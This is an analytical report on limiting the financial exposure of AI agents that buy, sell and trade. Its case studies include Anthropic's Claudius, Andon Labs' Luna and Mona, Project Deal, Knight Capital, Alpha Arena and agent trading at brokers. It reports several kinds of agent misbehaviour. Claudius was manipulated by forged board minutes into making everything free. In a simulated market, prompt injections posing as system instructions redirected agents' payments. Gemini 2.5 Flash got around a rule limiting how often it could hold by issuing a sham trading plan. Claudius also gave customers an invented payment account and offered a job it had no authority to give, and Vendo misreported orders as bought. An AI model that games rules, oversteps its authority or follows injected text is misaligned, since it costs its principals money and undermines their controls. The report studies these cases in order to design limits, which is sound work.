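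The second version began well, with Cash ending the free promotion and Claudius again rejecting price cuts and odd requests. Long then produced two forged documents. One described the business as a public-benefit corporation meant to bring fun to the newsroom, and the other was the minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's authority to approve anything and halted all for-profit sales.

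Claudius recognised the minutes as a probable fraud and warned its manager, Cash, which told it to accept no instructions without confirmation from someone named as a board member. After more discussion, Cash accepted the board's decision anyway, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long conversation had filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, and that the agent had lost track of its goals. Anthropic also said the model in this trial had fewer safeguards than the ones its customers use.

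### Losses without a purchase

The $80 limit had no effect on the second giveaway, because giving stock away doesn't require an order. If the shelves hold goods that cost $600, an agent that sets every price to zero can lose $600 without buying anything. The agent can also restock in orders within the limit and give those goods away.

For a shop, the exposure formula therefore needs another term, because the principal can lose the value of the stock the agent may give away as well as the cash it may spend. Incoming payments are also at risk if the agent can tell customers where to send them. Each of these three risks needs its own control.

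| What went wrong | Did it need a purchase? | A control that would have limited it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claudius sold metal cubes below cost | Yes, but the loss came from the selling price | A minimum price in the checkout software |
| Claudius set all prices to zero | No | The same minimum price |
| Seymour Cash approved many refunds and store credits | No | A period cap on their total value |
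| Claudius sent customers to an invented payment account | No | Payment details that only a person can change |

A minimum price would also block some sensible sales. Shops have good reasons to sell some goods at a loss, such as sandwiches that expire tonight, so a person would have to approve those exceptions or set a weekly allowance for them. A small allowance makes sense because customers gain from the agent's mistakes. In the newsroom, for example, a reporter who won an argument with Claudius got a free snack.

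Newer agents resist at least the cruder tricks. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 Fortune editors and reporters tried to mislead Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior staff. Dozens of simultaneous requests caused more trouble. Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything in a rush the night before the event. The card issuer or the wallet has to keep the running total for a period cap, because a principal shouldn't rely on notes like these.

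Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune that the vending machine at Anthropic now runs so well that he doubts people could do much better. He stands to gain from that conclusion, but it fits the improvement Anthropic reported in phase two. He also said agents do best in simple businesses, and that shops and cafés are messier.

### Andon Market: a budget and a company card

Andon Labs had already opened such a shop in San Francisco in April 2026. Observer reports that Petersson and his co-founder, Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. They wrote in their launch post, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, that Luna could "do whatever it wanted" with the space. Luna found contractors on Yelp, chose the stock and recruited two full-time workers.

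The founders limited Luna's spending mainly by setting a budget of $100,000. Observer mentions no per-transaction cap, approval threshold or allowlist. The budget was a hundred times the balance that Claudius had at the Wall Street Journal. Comparing it with the $80 limit overstates the increase, because that limit applied to a single order and the $100,000 has to cover everything the shop buys.

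KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna placed large unnecessary orders in the first two weeks. These included candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna had spent roughly $13,000 by about the end of the first month, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. The agent predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU that this was unlikely.

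They were right. Luna later estimated the shop's operating costs at about $14,300 a month and its revenue at $6,000 to $8,000, a monthly loss of $6,300 to $8,300. Actual revenue was lower, at about $20,000 after roughly five months, or $4,000 a month, according to the German trade publication etailment. Just over $60,000 of the budget remained. Pricing may be part of the problem, since Luna was charging $48 for a book with a regular price of $25. A spending limit does not stop an agent from charging too much, as Luna sometimes does, or too little, as Claudius did.

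Reports disagree about the cost of the AI itself. Etailment puts it at about $20,000 over the five months, roughly the same as revenue. SFGate's reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found revenue "lagging far behind" the computing bill. Both say the balance had fallen to around $60,000.

The shop has probably lost more than the $40,000 drop in Luna's balance. If all the revenue went back into the budget, Luna could have spent at most about $60,000 in five months. Rent for those months comes to $37,500 and the AI to another $20,000, which leaves about $2,500 for stock, contractors and two full-time wages. That isn't enough to cover them all, so Andon Labs must have paid some of these bills from other money.

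The budget itself hasn't stopped anything yet because it hasn't run out. At about $8,000 a month, the remaining $60,000 would last seven or eight months, until roughly spring 2027. Andon Labs would then have to decide whether to add money, but a mistake of a few thousand dollars is far too small to force that decision.

### How much people step in

People at Andon Labs stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour rules, according to a Spiegel Online report relayed by etailment. In August they also intervened over an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and asked whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people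 at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

A spending rule that an agent writes for itself could disappear in the same way. If Luna decided in April to spend no more than $500 a month on candles, it might no longer follow that rule in August. If the card issuer enforced the limit, it would still work even if Luna had forgotten it.

The dismissed worker had also charged snacks to the shop's credit card, according to SFGate. A limit on a shared card has to apply to the people who can use it as well as the agent, and an unexplained payment may come from either.

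It is unclear how much Luna decides on its own. Petersson told Fortune that his company's agents run businesses without a single human decision-maker. SFGate's reporter concluded that people still have to rubber-stamp every decision Luna makes. One of the shop's clerks told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store," and described the AI as having a checklist. If the reporter is right, Luna has much less freedom than its large budget suggests, because people informally approve its spending. The overordering suggests that these approvals didn't catch every mistake in the first weeks.

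### Rent, wages and other promises

Luna's $100,000 budget doesn't cover the lease, which comes to 2.7 times as much: $270,000 over 36 months, at $7,500 a month. Rent alone would use up the budget in a little over 13 months. If Andon Labs had closed the shop after five months, it would still have owed up to $232,500 for the remaining 31, unless the landlord released it or found another tenant.

Andon Labs signed the lease itself, so the rent wasn't overspending by Luna. If an agent could sign such a lease, the first payment of $7,500 would pass a $10,000 per-transaction cap and each later payment would pass a $10,000 monthly cap, but the principal would be liable for $270,000. A prefunded balance would stop the payments once it was empty, but it wouldn't cancel the debt. An agent that can sign contracts needs a separate limit on their total value, counted on the day it signs them.

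Borrowing has a similar effect, because it adds money to the balance and the principal has to repay that money. Luna has applied for a loan, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report. If a shop with a $100,000 budget borrowed $50,000, the principal could lose $150,000 plus interest.

An agent can make smaller commitments in an ordinary chat. Claudius's onion contract covered 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. The employee would buy the onions directly in January, and the shop would pay the difference if the market price was higher. Every extra 10 cents a pound would have cost the shop $40, and a doubled price would have cost it $260. No money would have changed hands on the day of the agreement, so a cap on purchases would not have blocked the deal.

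Claudius also tried to hire a security guard after an employee reported thefts from the fridge. It offered that employee the job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Another employee told Claudius that it had no authority to hire anyone. A full-time guard at that rate would have cost $400 a week, five times the later $80 order limit.

Some arrangements put less cash at risk but add a debt. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice from the shop's website, mentions consignment deals, in which a shop normally displays an artist's work and pays for it only after a sale. The agent can therefore fill a shelf without spending anything, but if the agent gave the work away, the shop would probably still owe the artist.

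Andon Labs itself makes the largest of these promises, the workers' wages. It formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, so they will be paid even if its agent, Luna, runs out of money. The company must therefore keep paying wages however badly Luna trades.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs repeated the experiment in Sweden in spring 2026 with an agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that Mona received a lease, a budget and full authority over a café's operations. Observer reported first-week sales of 10,000 kronor, or about $1,068.

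A price limit does little to stop an agent from buying useless goods, as Mona's purchases show. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff expected them to explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

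Eggs and canned tomatoes are cheap and come from ordinary food suppliers, so these orders could pass both a per-transaction cap and an allowlist. Anyone who worked in the kitchen could have rejected them at a glance. For a shop like this, it may make sense to have a staff member approve any order for a new product, whatever it costs. The staff know what the kitchen can use, and they have to deal with the delivery.

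*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November 2026 sales had fallen to fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the cost of running Mona matched or exceeded the day's revenue. On those days, the café had no revenue left to cover the coffee, the premises or the baristas.

### Why Andon Labs gave an agent so much

Andon Labs presents Luna's $100,000 budget as a test, and does not claim that Luna had already shown it could be trusted with the money. In a blog post that Observer quotes, the founders wrote that they expect others to hand businesses to AI, and would rather do it first while "monitoring every interaction" and measuring how much autonomy an agent can responsibly have. They don't intend to build a chain of AI-run shops. Backlund told Observer that the world lacks good measurements of what AI can do. Petersson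 says his goal is to automate every part of an organisation, and he treats the parts that fail as evidence of how far away that is.

These reasons for giving an agent a whole business only indirectly explain the size of the budget. Luna needed enough money to fit out a shop, stock it and survive some bad months. With $1,000, it would have run out of money before anyone learned how it manages staff or suppliers. The founders hope to keep Luna running for the full three years and switch to better models as they are released. They told KTVU that a future model might make the shop profitable.

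For Andon Labs, a bad order, such as one for 120 eggs, is partly a research result. The approval formula counts it only as a loss, which is correct for an ordinary shopkeeper, who learns nothing worth the money from it. A research company can therefore sensibly skip reviews that an ordinary business should pay for, so the size of Luna's budget is weak evidence of how much other principals should delegate.

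The company is also developing a product, Pion, the platform behind its own shops. It announced Pion in September 2026 as a research preview with a waiting list. Slashdot describes it as a way to hand a business to agents with access to email, a phone, a browser and banking. Customers will be risking their own money, and most will want the agent to make a profit.

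## Project Deal: $100 per agent, and losses a cap cannot see

Claudius lost most of its money as a seller. In December 2025, Anthropic had agents both buy and sell in a one-week market for employees' belongings at its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that 69 employees each got an agent with $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how the agent should bargain. The answers shaped the agent's instructions. The agents then listed goods, made offers and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. Anthropic says it does not think people should use agents this way outside an experiment.

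The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. The average agent made 2.7 purchases and spent about $58, well short of its $100. The agents never held any money. After the trial, Anthropic gave each participant a gift card for $100, plus whatever their agent had earned and minus whatever it had spent.

### What a weaker agent cost

Anthropic ran the market four times at once, with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. People exchanged goods only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus runs. They didn't learn which run was real, or how the runs differed, until they had answered a survey.

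Anthropic compared prices for the same items and estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so a Haiku buyer paid about 12% more, or $6.60 over 2.7 purchases. The difference could be much larger on a single item. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but these averages cover different goods, and the $2.45 same-item estimate accounts for less than half of the gap.

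Participants hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated Opus agents' deals 4.05 on average and Haiku agents' deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run. In a group this small, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so some may have noticed a difference that the survey was too small to detect.

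Bargaining instructions made no measurable difference either. Buyers who told their agents to negotiate hard paid 56 cents more on average, which is well within the range of chance.

These results come from a friendly market. The participants were volunteers who would meet their colleagues to hand over the goods, and one asked his agent not to come across as a haggler. They were also spending money their employer had given them. Companies selling to strangers would probably push harder, which could widen the gap between strong and weak agents. But second-hand goods have no list price, which left more room for haggling than a new phone cable would.

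### A bad purchase within the cap

Suppose an agent with a per-transaction cap of $100 pays $65 for an item that other shops sell for $50. The card issuer approves the payment because it is under the cap, but the principal has lost $15, or 30% of what the item is worth.

The cap does limit this loss. The agent can't pay more than $100, so it can overpay by at most $50 on a $50 item and $90 on a $10 item. A $60 cap would have stopped the bad purchase, but it would also stop the agent from paying $65 for something worth $90. The card issuer would need to know what each item is worth to tell these purchases apart.

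A period cap has the same weakness. If an agent overpays by 30% on everything and spends its full monthly cap of $650, it gets goods worth $500. The principal loses $1,800 a year without the agent ever exceeding its limit.

In the approval formula, this agent has a 100% error rate and loses 23% of the price on each purchase. With a $2 review, the approval threshold is 2 / (1 × 0.23), or about $9, compared with $400 for the agent with a 1% error rate. Reviews only help if the reviewer knows what other shops charge.

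A cap can also raise the price if the seller learns of it. In one run of Project Deal, the agent that bought the folding bike spoke like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, as its owner had asked. In its first message, it told every seller that it had "up to $100 burnin' a hole in my pocket".

Even a secret budget can make an agent less careful. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents haggle over real products, from electronics to houses. Each buyer knew the retail price and was told to pay as little as possible. Budgets ranged from 20% below the estimated wholesale price to 20% above the retail price. Buyers with large budgets gave in sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products. Some paid more than the retail price. Others went over their budgets, which were soft limits. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, but the result suggests a simple precaution.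 A principal can set the card's cap at $100 and give the agent a budget of $60, with instructions to ask before spending more.

### Choosing among offers

An agent that doesn't haggle can still waste money by picking the wrong offer. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The researchers scored each purchase as

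customer's gain = V × F − P

where P is the price and V is twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. A customer who pays $20 for a meal that usually costs $20 therefore gains $20 if the restaurant has the outdoor seating, and loses $20 if it doesn't. A card issuer would approve both payments.

The agents took the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it every time in some tests. Even GPT-4.1, which did best, took the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third contractor's 13%. Taking the first offer costs nothing when the offers are equal, but an agent with this habit will also miss a better offer that arrives a moment later.

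When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses lie. These businesses invented awards and customer numbers, warned of food poisoning at other restaurants, or used prompt injections that posed as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, but the injections often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business.

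Agents have other weaknesses on an ordinary shop page. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, a team led from Columbia Business School, built a mock shop that displayed eight Amazon products in two rows, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges. They mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These models almost never exceeded a budget stated in their instructions, but staying within budget did not guarantee the best price. When several products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheapest about 9% of the time.

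The researchers also estimated how much more a seller could charge for a product with an "Overall Pick" badge without losing sales. In their model of Claude Sonnet 4's choices, the badge adds 1.060 to a product's appeal, while the price subtracts 1.623 times its natural logarithm. The badge therefore makes up for a price increase by a factor of

e^(1.060 / 1.623) ≈ 1.92

A $50 item with the badge could be priced at $96 and sell as well as before, and the payment would still pass a $100 cap. By the same method, the badge offset a 65% price increase with GPT-4.1 and a 138% increase with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling in price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1.

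These figures come from a fitted curve, so they are rough for price changes this large. Favouring the badge may be sensible if the shop gives it to good products, but favouring the top row is harder to defend here because the researchers assigned positions at random.

### Newer models

AI companies have since released newer versions of all these models. A later poster by Besbes and colleagues lists Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and reports the same broad findings. The effect of position varies by model, endorsements from the shop attract agents, and "sponsored" tags put them off.

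A product's position may matter less when the agent reasons for longer. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five models with data on human shoppers, using 7,000 sessions. The agents looked at more products than people did, and a low ranking deterred them less. Position affected their choices mainly at low reasoning effort. A principal can probably reduce this bias by paying for more computing, which makes sense for a $400 flight but maybe not for a $6 cable.

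Sellers' claims still influence recent models. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (Alhamoud) reports tests of 19 persuasion techniques on seven models, including GPT-5.4. The techniques affected how every model ranked products.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured such effects in money. They offered agents two matched products, added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of them, and raised its price until the agents chose it only half the time. For six kinds of sentence, agents chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time when the prices were equal. The price increase that cancelled this advantage ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from 80 cents to $10.70 on a $50 item. Their main test model was GPT-4o, so newer agents may respond differently. A true popularity claim can be useful information, but an agent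 that reads only the product page cannot check whether the claim is true.

Some current models also seem to favour their makers' products. The newsletter Latent Space found that Anthropic's Fable and Opus models tended to recommend Claude Code, while OpenAI's Sol and Astra tended to recommend Codex. These were only recommendations, but an agent that buys software could have the same preference.

The evidence for first-offer bias is older. Bansal and colleagues tested models from 2025, and agents that people use now may be more patient.

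### Catching a poor purchase

A person who approves each purchase will catch some of these losses and miss others. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. He would have spotted that mistake immediately, though a price check might have missed it because the price could have been fair. But the survey suggests that he might well have approved an overpayment of $2.45.

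Software is better suited to checking prices. For example, it could hold any payment that is more than 10% above the median price of the same product at other shops. For the $50 item, the limit would be $55, so the $65 payment would be held for a person to review. The rule works only when there is an exact product to look up, so it would do little for a broken bike. The comparison prices must also come from a source that the seller doesn't control. Otherwise a dishonest shop could claim that the item usually costs $130.

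For goods and services without a standard price, the principal can require several quotes. Suppose sellers' prices are spread evenly between $40 and $70. An agent that takes the first offer pays $55 on average, while the lowest of n independent quotes averages

40 + 30 / (n + 1)

With three quotes, the average is $47.50, a saving of $7.50. With nine, it is $43, so six more quotes save only another $4.50. Because of the first-offer bias, the model probably shouldn't decide when to stop looking. Ordinary software can hold the payment until three quotes have arrived, discard any that fail a stated requirement, and select the cheapest of the rest. This method fails if one owner runs all three shops.

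Instructions can help a little. In the Columbia-led experiments, telling agents to ignore position barely reduced the bias, but also telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge.

Checks after purchase can reveal a pattern that is invisible in any single payment. Suppose the principal's estimates of fair prices have a standard error of 20%. Over n purchases, the error in the average is 20% / √n. For an overpayment of 12%, as with Haiku buyers, to be twice that error, n has to be

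(2 × 20 / 12)² ≈ 11

Detecting a 3% overpayment takes about 178 purchases. In a typical run, each Project Deal participant had two or three purchases, so most had little chance of noticing a weak agent. Anthropic could measure the difference because it had 782 deals across the four runs.

A principal who doesn't want to wait for 178 purchases can test the agent beforehand. ABxLab, a tool from the MIT Media Lab, sits between an agent and an existing website. It can change a price or a rating, or add a sales message, and record what the agent does. A company could use it to see how much extra its agent will pay for a product with a badge before giving the agent a payment card.

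## Automated trading: Knight Capital and AI models given $10,000 each

A principal usually has time to notice when a shopping agent overpays by a few dollars, but trading software can make more than a thousand trades a second. On 1 August 2012, a fault in such software cost Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The software was not an AI agent, but Knight relied on some of the kinds of limits that principals now set for agents.

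### The server that missed an update

Knight's SMARS program received customers' orders, known as parent orders, and sent each one to the exchanges as one or more child orders. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), SMARS still contained code called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

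In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting once used to switch on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg ran. It kept sending child orders because it no longer detected that the parent orders had been filled.

Only 212 parent orders, all small retail orders, went through the faulty code. They produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per parent order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Its loss came to about 7% of the combined value of these positions. Its trading also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by more than 10%.

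Knight's staff had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but they didn't usually read messages of that type. Senior employees saw large positions building up at the opening. Technicians then tried to fix the fault while SMARS was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg there too. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. The exposure formula includes the hours until someone notices and stops the agent, and most of Knight's loss probably came after staff had noticed the problem but before they stopped the trading.

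### A $2 million limit on paper

Knight used an internal account, called the 33 Account, to hold trades that it couldn't match to a customer's order, and the unwanted trades began to pile up there. The account had a position limit of $2 million, but the unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. At the average pace of that morning, they would have passed the limit in about one second.

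Nothing happened when the account passed its $2 million limit, because Knight had not connected the limit to SMARS, the system that sent the orders. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. It didn't display the limits either, so employees had to know the $2 million figure to see that the account had passed it. This was weaker than a soft limit, because a soft limit is at least given to the agent as an instruction, and SMARS was never given this limit.

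If the limit had blocked further orders and Knight had still lost 7%, the loss would have been about $140,000. A check that lagged by 30 seconds, as Stripe's running total for cards can, would have let through about $74 million of trades, at a loss of about $5 million. Knight knew how to build a working limit, since it had one that automatically shut down certain strategies in one of its trading groups when their losses grew too large.

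### Why small orders get past a per-order limit

The average trade on 1 August was for about 100 shares and added roughly $1,700 to Knight's positions. Some orders may have been larger, since an exchange can fill one order in several trades, but a limit of $10,000 per order would probably have allowed nearly all of them. The limit would have had to be 50 cents per order, less than the price of almost any listed share, to keep 4 million orders of equal size within $2 million.

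Knight's limit on price didn't help either. It required an order's price to be within 9.5% of the market price, but the faulty orders could stay within that range. The limit also didn't apply to orders that Knight received before the market opened, which included the 212.

A limit on the total would have worked. Comparing the orders that entered SMARS with those that left it would have worked too, and the SEC gives this as an example of a missing control. Each small retail order led to trades in 1.9 million shares on average, and simple software could have caught that mismatch in the first second. A principal can apply the same check to a shopping agent, because a request for one pair of headphones should lead to one payment.

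### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers access to one. As set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it requires a broker to do the following:

1. Set a credit or capital threshold in advance for each customer and for itself, with narrower thresholds for particular stocks or sectors where appropriate.
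2. Reject any order that would take the total over the threshold.
3. Reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier orders. The broker has to consider orders one by one or over a short period.
4. Make these checks before the order reaches the market, and send its surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.
5. Keep the financial controls under its own "direct and exclusive control", so that a customer cannot loosen them.
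6. Review the controls at least once a year and have its chief executive certify that they comply with the rule.

The total in the second step should include unfilled orders. Suppose a customer with a threshold of $10,000 holds $6,000 of shares and has $3,000 of unfilled orders. A new order for $2,000 could bring the total to $11,000, so the broker should reject it. Knight had position limits for some trading groups, but those limits did not count unfilled orders.

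Five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate that, through a drafting error, stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The reviews behind it had never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data, but it fixed the system involved without checking whether others could fail in a similar way. Knight settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2013), it was the first enforcement action under the rule.

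The rule's financial limits protect the broker, and through it the market, more than the customer. A customer with $10,000 in cash can lose all of it on bad trades without costing the broker anything, so someone who lets an AI agent trade still needs to set their own limit.

### Six models with $10,000 each

In October 2025 the research firm Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money and let them trade for 17 days without human intervention. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the rules of this contest, called Alpha Arena. The models traded six cryptocurrencies on the Hyperliquid exchange. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices, technical indicators and the state of its account, but no news. It could bet on a rise or a fall, hold, or close a position, and its goal was to make as much profit as possible. With each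 new bet, it had to state the prices at which it would take a profit or cut a loss.

The main limits were the prefunded balance of $10,000 and the list of six coins. Each model decided how much to bet and how much to borrow.

ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances announced by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, and notes that the contest's website showed worse figures.

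| Model | Final balance | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models lost almost $18,000 of their $60,000. DeepSeek had more than doubled its money about a week before the end, but then lost nearly all of the gain. A prefunded balance grows with an agent's profits, so DeepSeek could have lost over $20,000 from that point. A principal who wants to keep the exposure at $10,000 has to move the profits out of the account.

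### How borrowing enlarges a budget

The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and have no expiry date. The trader puts down part of a position's value, called the margin, and in effect borrows the rest. Leverage is the value of the position divided by the trader's own money. If a trader puts everything into one position with leverage L, a price change of r changes the trader's money by

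L × r

so a fall of 1/L wipes it out. At 20 times leverage, that is a fall of 5%. The exchange normally closes the position a little earlier to protect itself.

On 19 October, for example, Claude's account was worth $10,259. Claude put down about $3,300 to buy 0.62 bitcoin at 20 times leverage, a position worth about $67,000. A per-transaction cap of $5,000 that counted only the cash put down would have allowed this trade. The exchange would have closed the position if bitcoin had fallen 3.8%. Instead, bitcoin rose 2.8% within 16 hours, which triggered an automatic sale at a profit of about $1,840 before fees, or 18% of the account.

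Just before that sale, Claude held positions in three coins worth about $91,000 in total, with $12,300 in the account. A 13.5% fall in all three would have wiped out the account. Without borrowing, Claude would have lost everything only if the coins had become worthless.

The $10,000 balance still limited the loss, as long as the exchange could close losing positions in time. A principal who also wants to limit how quickly the money can be lost has to cap the full value of the positions or forbid borrowing.

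Nof1 allowed borrowing because Hyperliquid's customers normally trade that way, and because it speeds up results and tests how the models handle risk. It also introduced leverage, and told the models to make fewer and larger bets, because in early trials they traded so often that fees wiped out their small gains. But borrowing increases the cost of each trade relative to the account. If opening and closing a position costs 0.1% of its value, a model with ten times leverage pays 1% of its account each time, and twenty such trades cost it about 18%.

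### What 17 days of returns reveal

Qwen3-Max's profit is weak evidence that it can trade. Suppose the coins' prices have a volatility of 50% a year and a model holds them at five times leverage. Its account then has a volatility of 250% a year, which over 17 days is

250% × √(17/365) ≈ 54%

A trader with no skill would often gain or lose more than Qwen's 22%.

The Sharpe ratio, which Nof1 showed the models during the contest, is a trader's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of the returns. A trader with an annual ratio of S needs about (2/S)² years before the average return is twice its standard error. At a respectable ratio of 1, that takes four years. To be distinguishable from chance in 17 days, a trader would need a ratio of about 9. Borrowing doesn't reduce the time needed, because it multiplies the average return and the volatility equally.

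Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated random trades in the same coins as the models, with similar leverage and frequency. About 10% of the simulations did as well as the best model had by late October, when it had more than doubled its money. With six independent random traders, the chance that at least one would do that well is about 47%, or somewhat lower if they tend to make the same bets. Ross concluded that none of the final results were better than random either.

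Nof1 acknowledged that the contest was short, that the sample was small and that the results depended on the wording of the prompt, and it did not claim to have found the best trading model. The rankings had also changed from one trial run to the next.

The models' habits were more consistent than their returns. Qwen3-Max placed the largest bets, often several times the size of GPT-5's, and reported the most confidence. Confidence had no apparent connection with results. A model that bets heavily in a short contest is likely to finish near the top or bottom, so Qwen3-Max may have been lucky.

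In one trial before the contest, Nof1 temporarily barred Gemini 2.5 Flash from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. To hold a fourth time, the model issued a new trading plan with a neutral explanation, which broke the sequence, and then went back to holding. This obeyed the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose. An agent could similarly get around a per-transaction cap by splitting one purchase into several.

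A later round gave eight models $10,000 each to trade US stocks. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that in May 2026 Nof1 was preparing a full second season, in which models could search the web, use more data and think for longer. Azhang said that giving a language model money and letting it run was "not a thing yet". The blogger Jim Moran, who co-founded a financial data company, considered most public contests of this kind too short and noisy to support firm conclusions.

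### What brokers allow in late 2026

Three weeks after that report, the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents. According to Robinhood (2026), the agent trades from a separate account and can reach only the money deposited there. The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. At first, agents could only buy shares and sell those they already held (Robinhood, *Trading with your agent*).

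Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* states that the agent, which trades in a separate account, can read the balances, account numbers and order history of all the customer's accounts at the firm. A prompt injection could therefore expose details of a retirement account even though the agent can't trade in it.

In September 2026 Robinhood added its own agents, which run on OpenAI or Anthropic models and will be available to millions of users (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes an approval step for each trade, which is on by default. Customers who turn it off rely mainly on the balance in the separate account to limit their losses, but they may sometimes lose more than that balance. According to Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading*, Robinhood has extended agent trading to options. Robinhood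 warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment. If agents can use those strategies, customers also need a limit on their use.

Interactive Brokers, another US broker, has tighter rules. Its standard service lets an agent prepare orders, but the customer has to submit each one. Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* describes a new service called Autonomous Trading, in which the agent trades without approval inside an "AI Partition", a part of the account that holds only cash the customer has moved there. The agent can trade shares and some options, but it can't borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks. Interactive Brokers also limits how much cash the partition can receive and slows the agent's orders. At Knight, a limit of one order a minute would have allowed about 45 orders before the firm stopped the system, instead of millions.

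To qualify for Autonomous Trading, a customer must approve and complete at least ten of the agent's trades, each worth $100 or more, over two weeks. Ten trades without a mistake would rule out only error rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence, so they are weak evidence that the agent is reliable. The trades don't have to be good, so the requirement mostly ensures that the customer has seen how the agent works. The firm plans to offer a test as an alternative to the ten trades.

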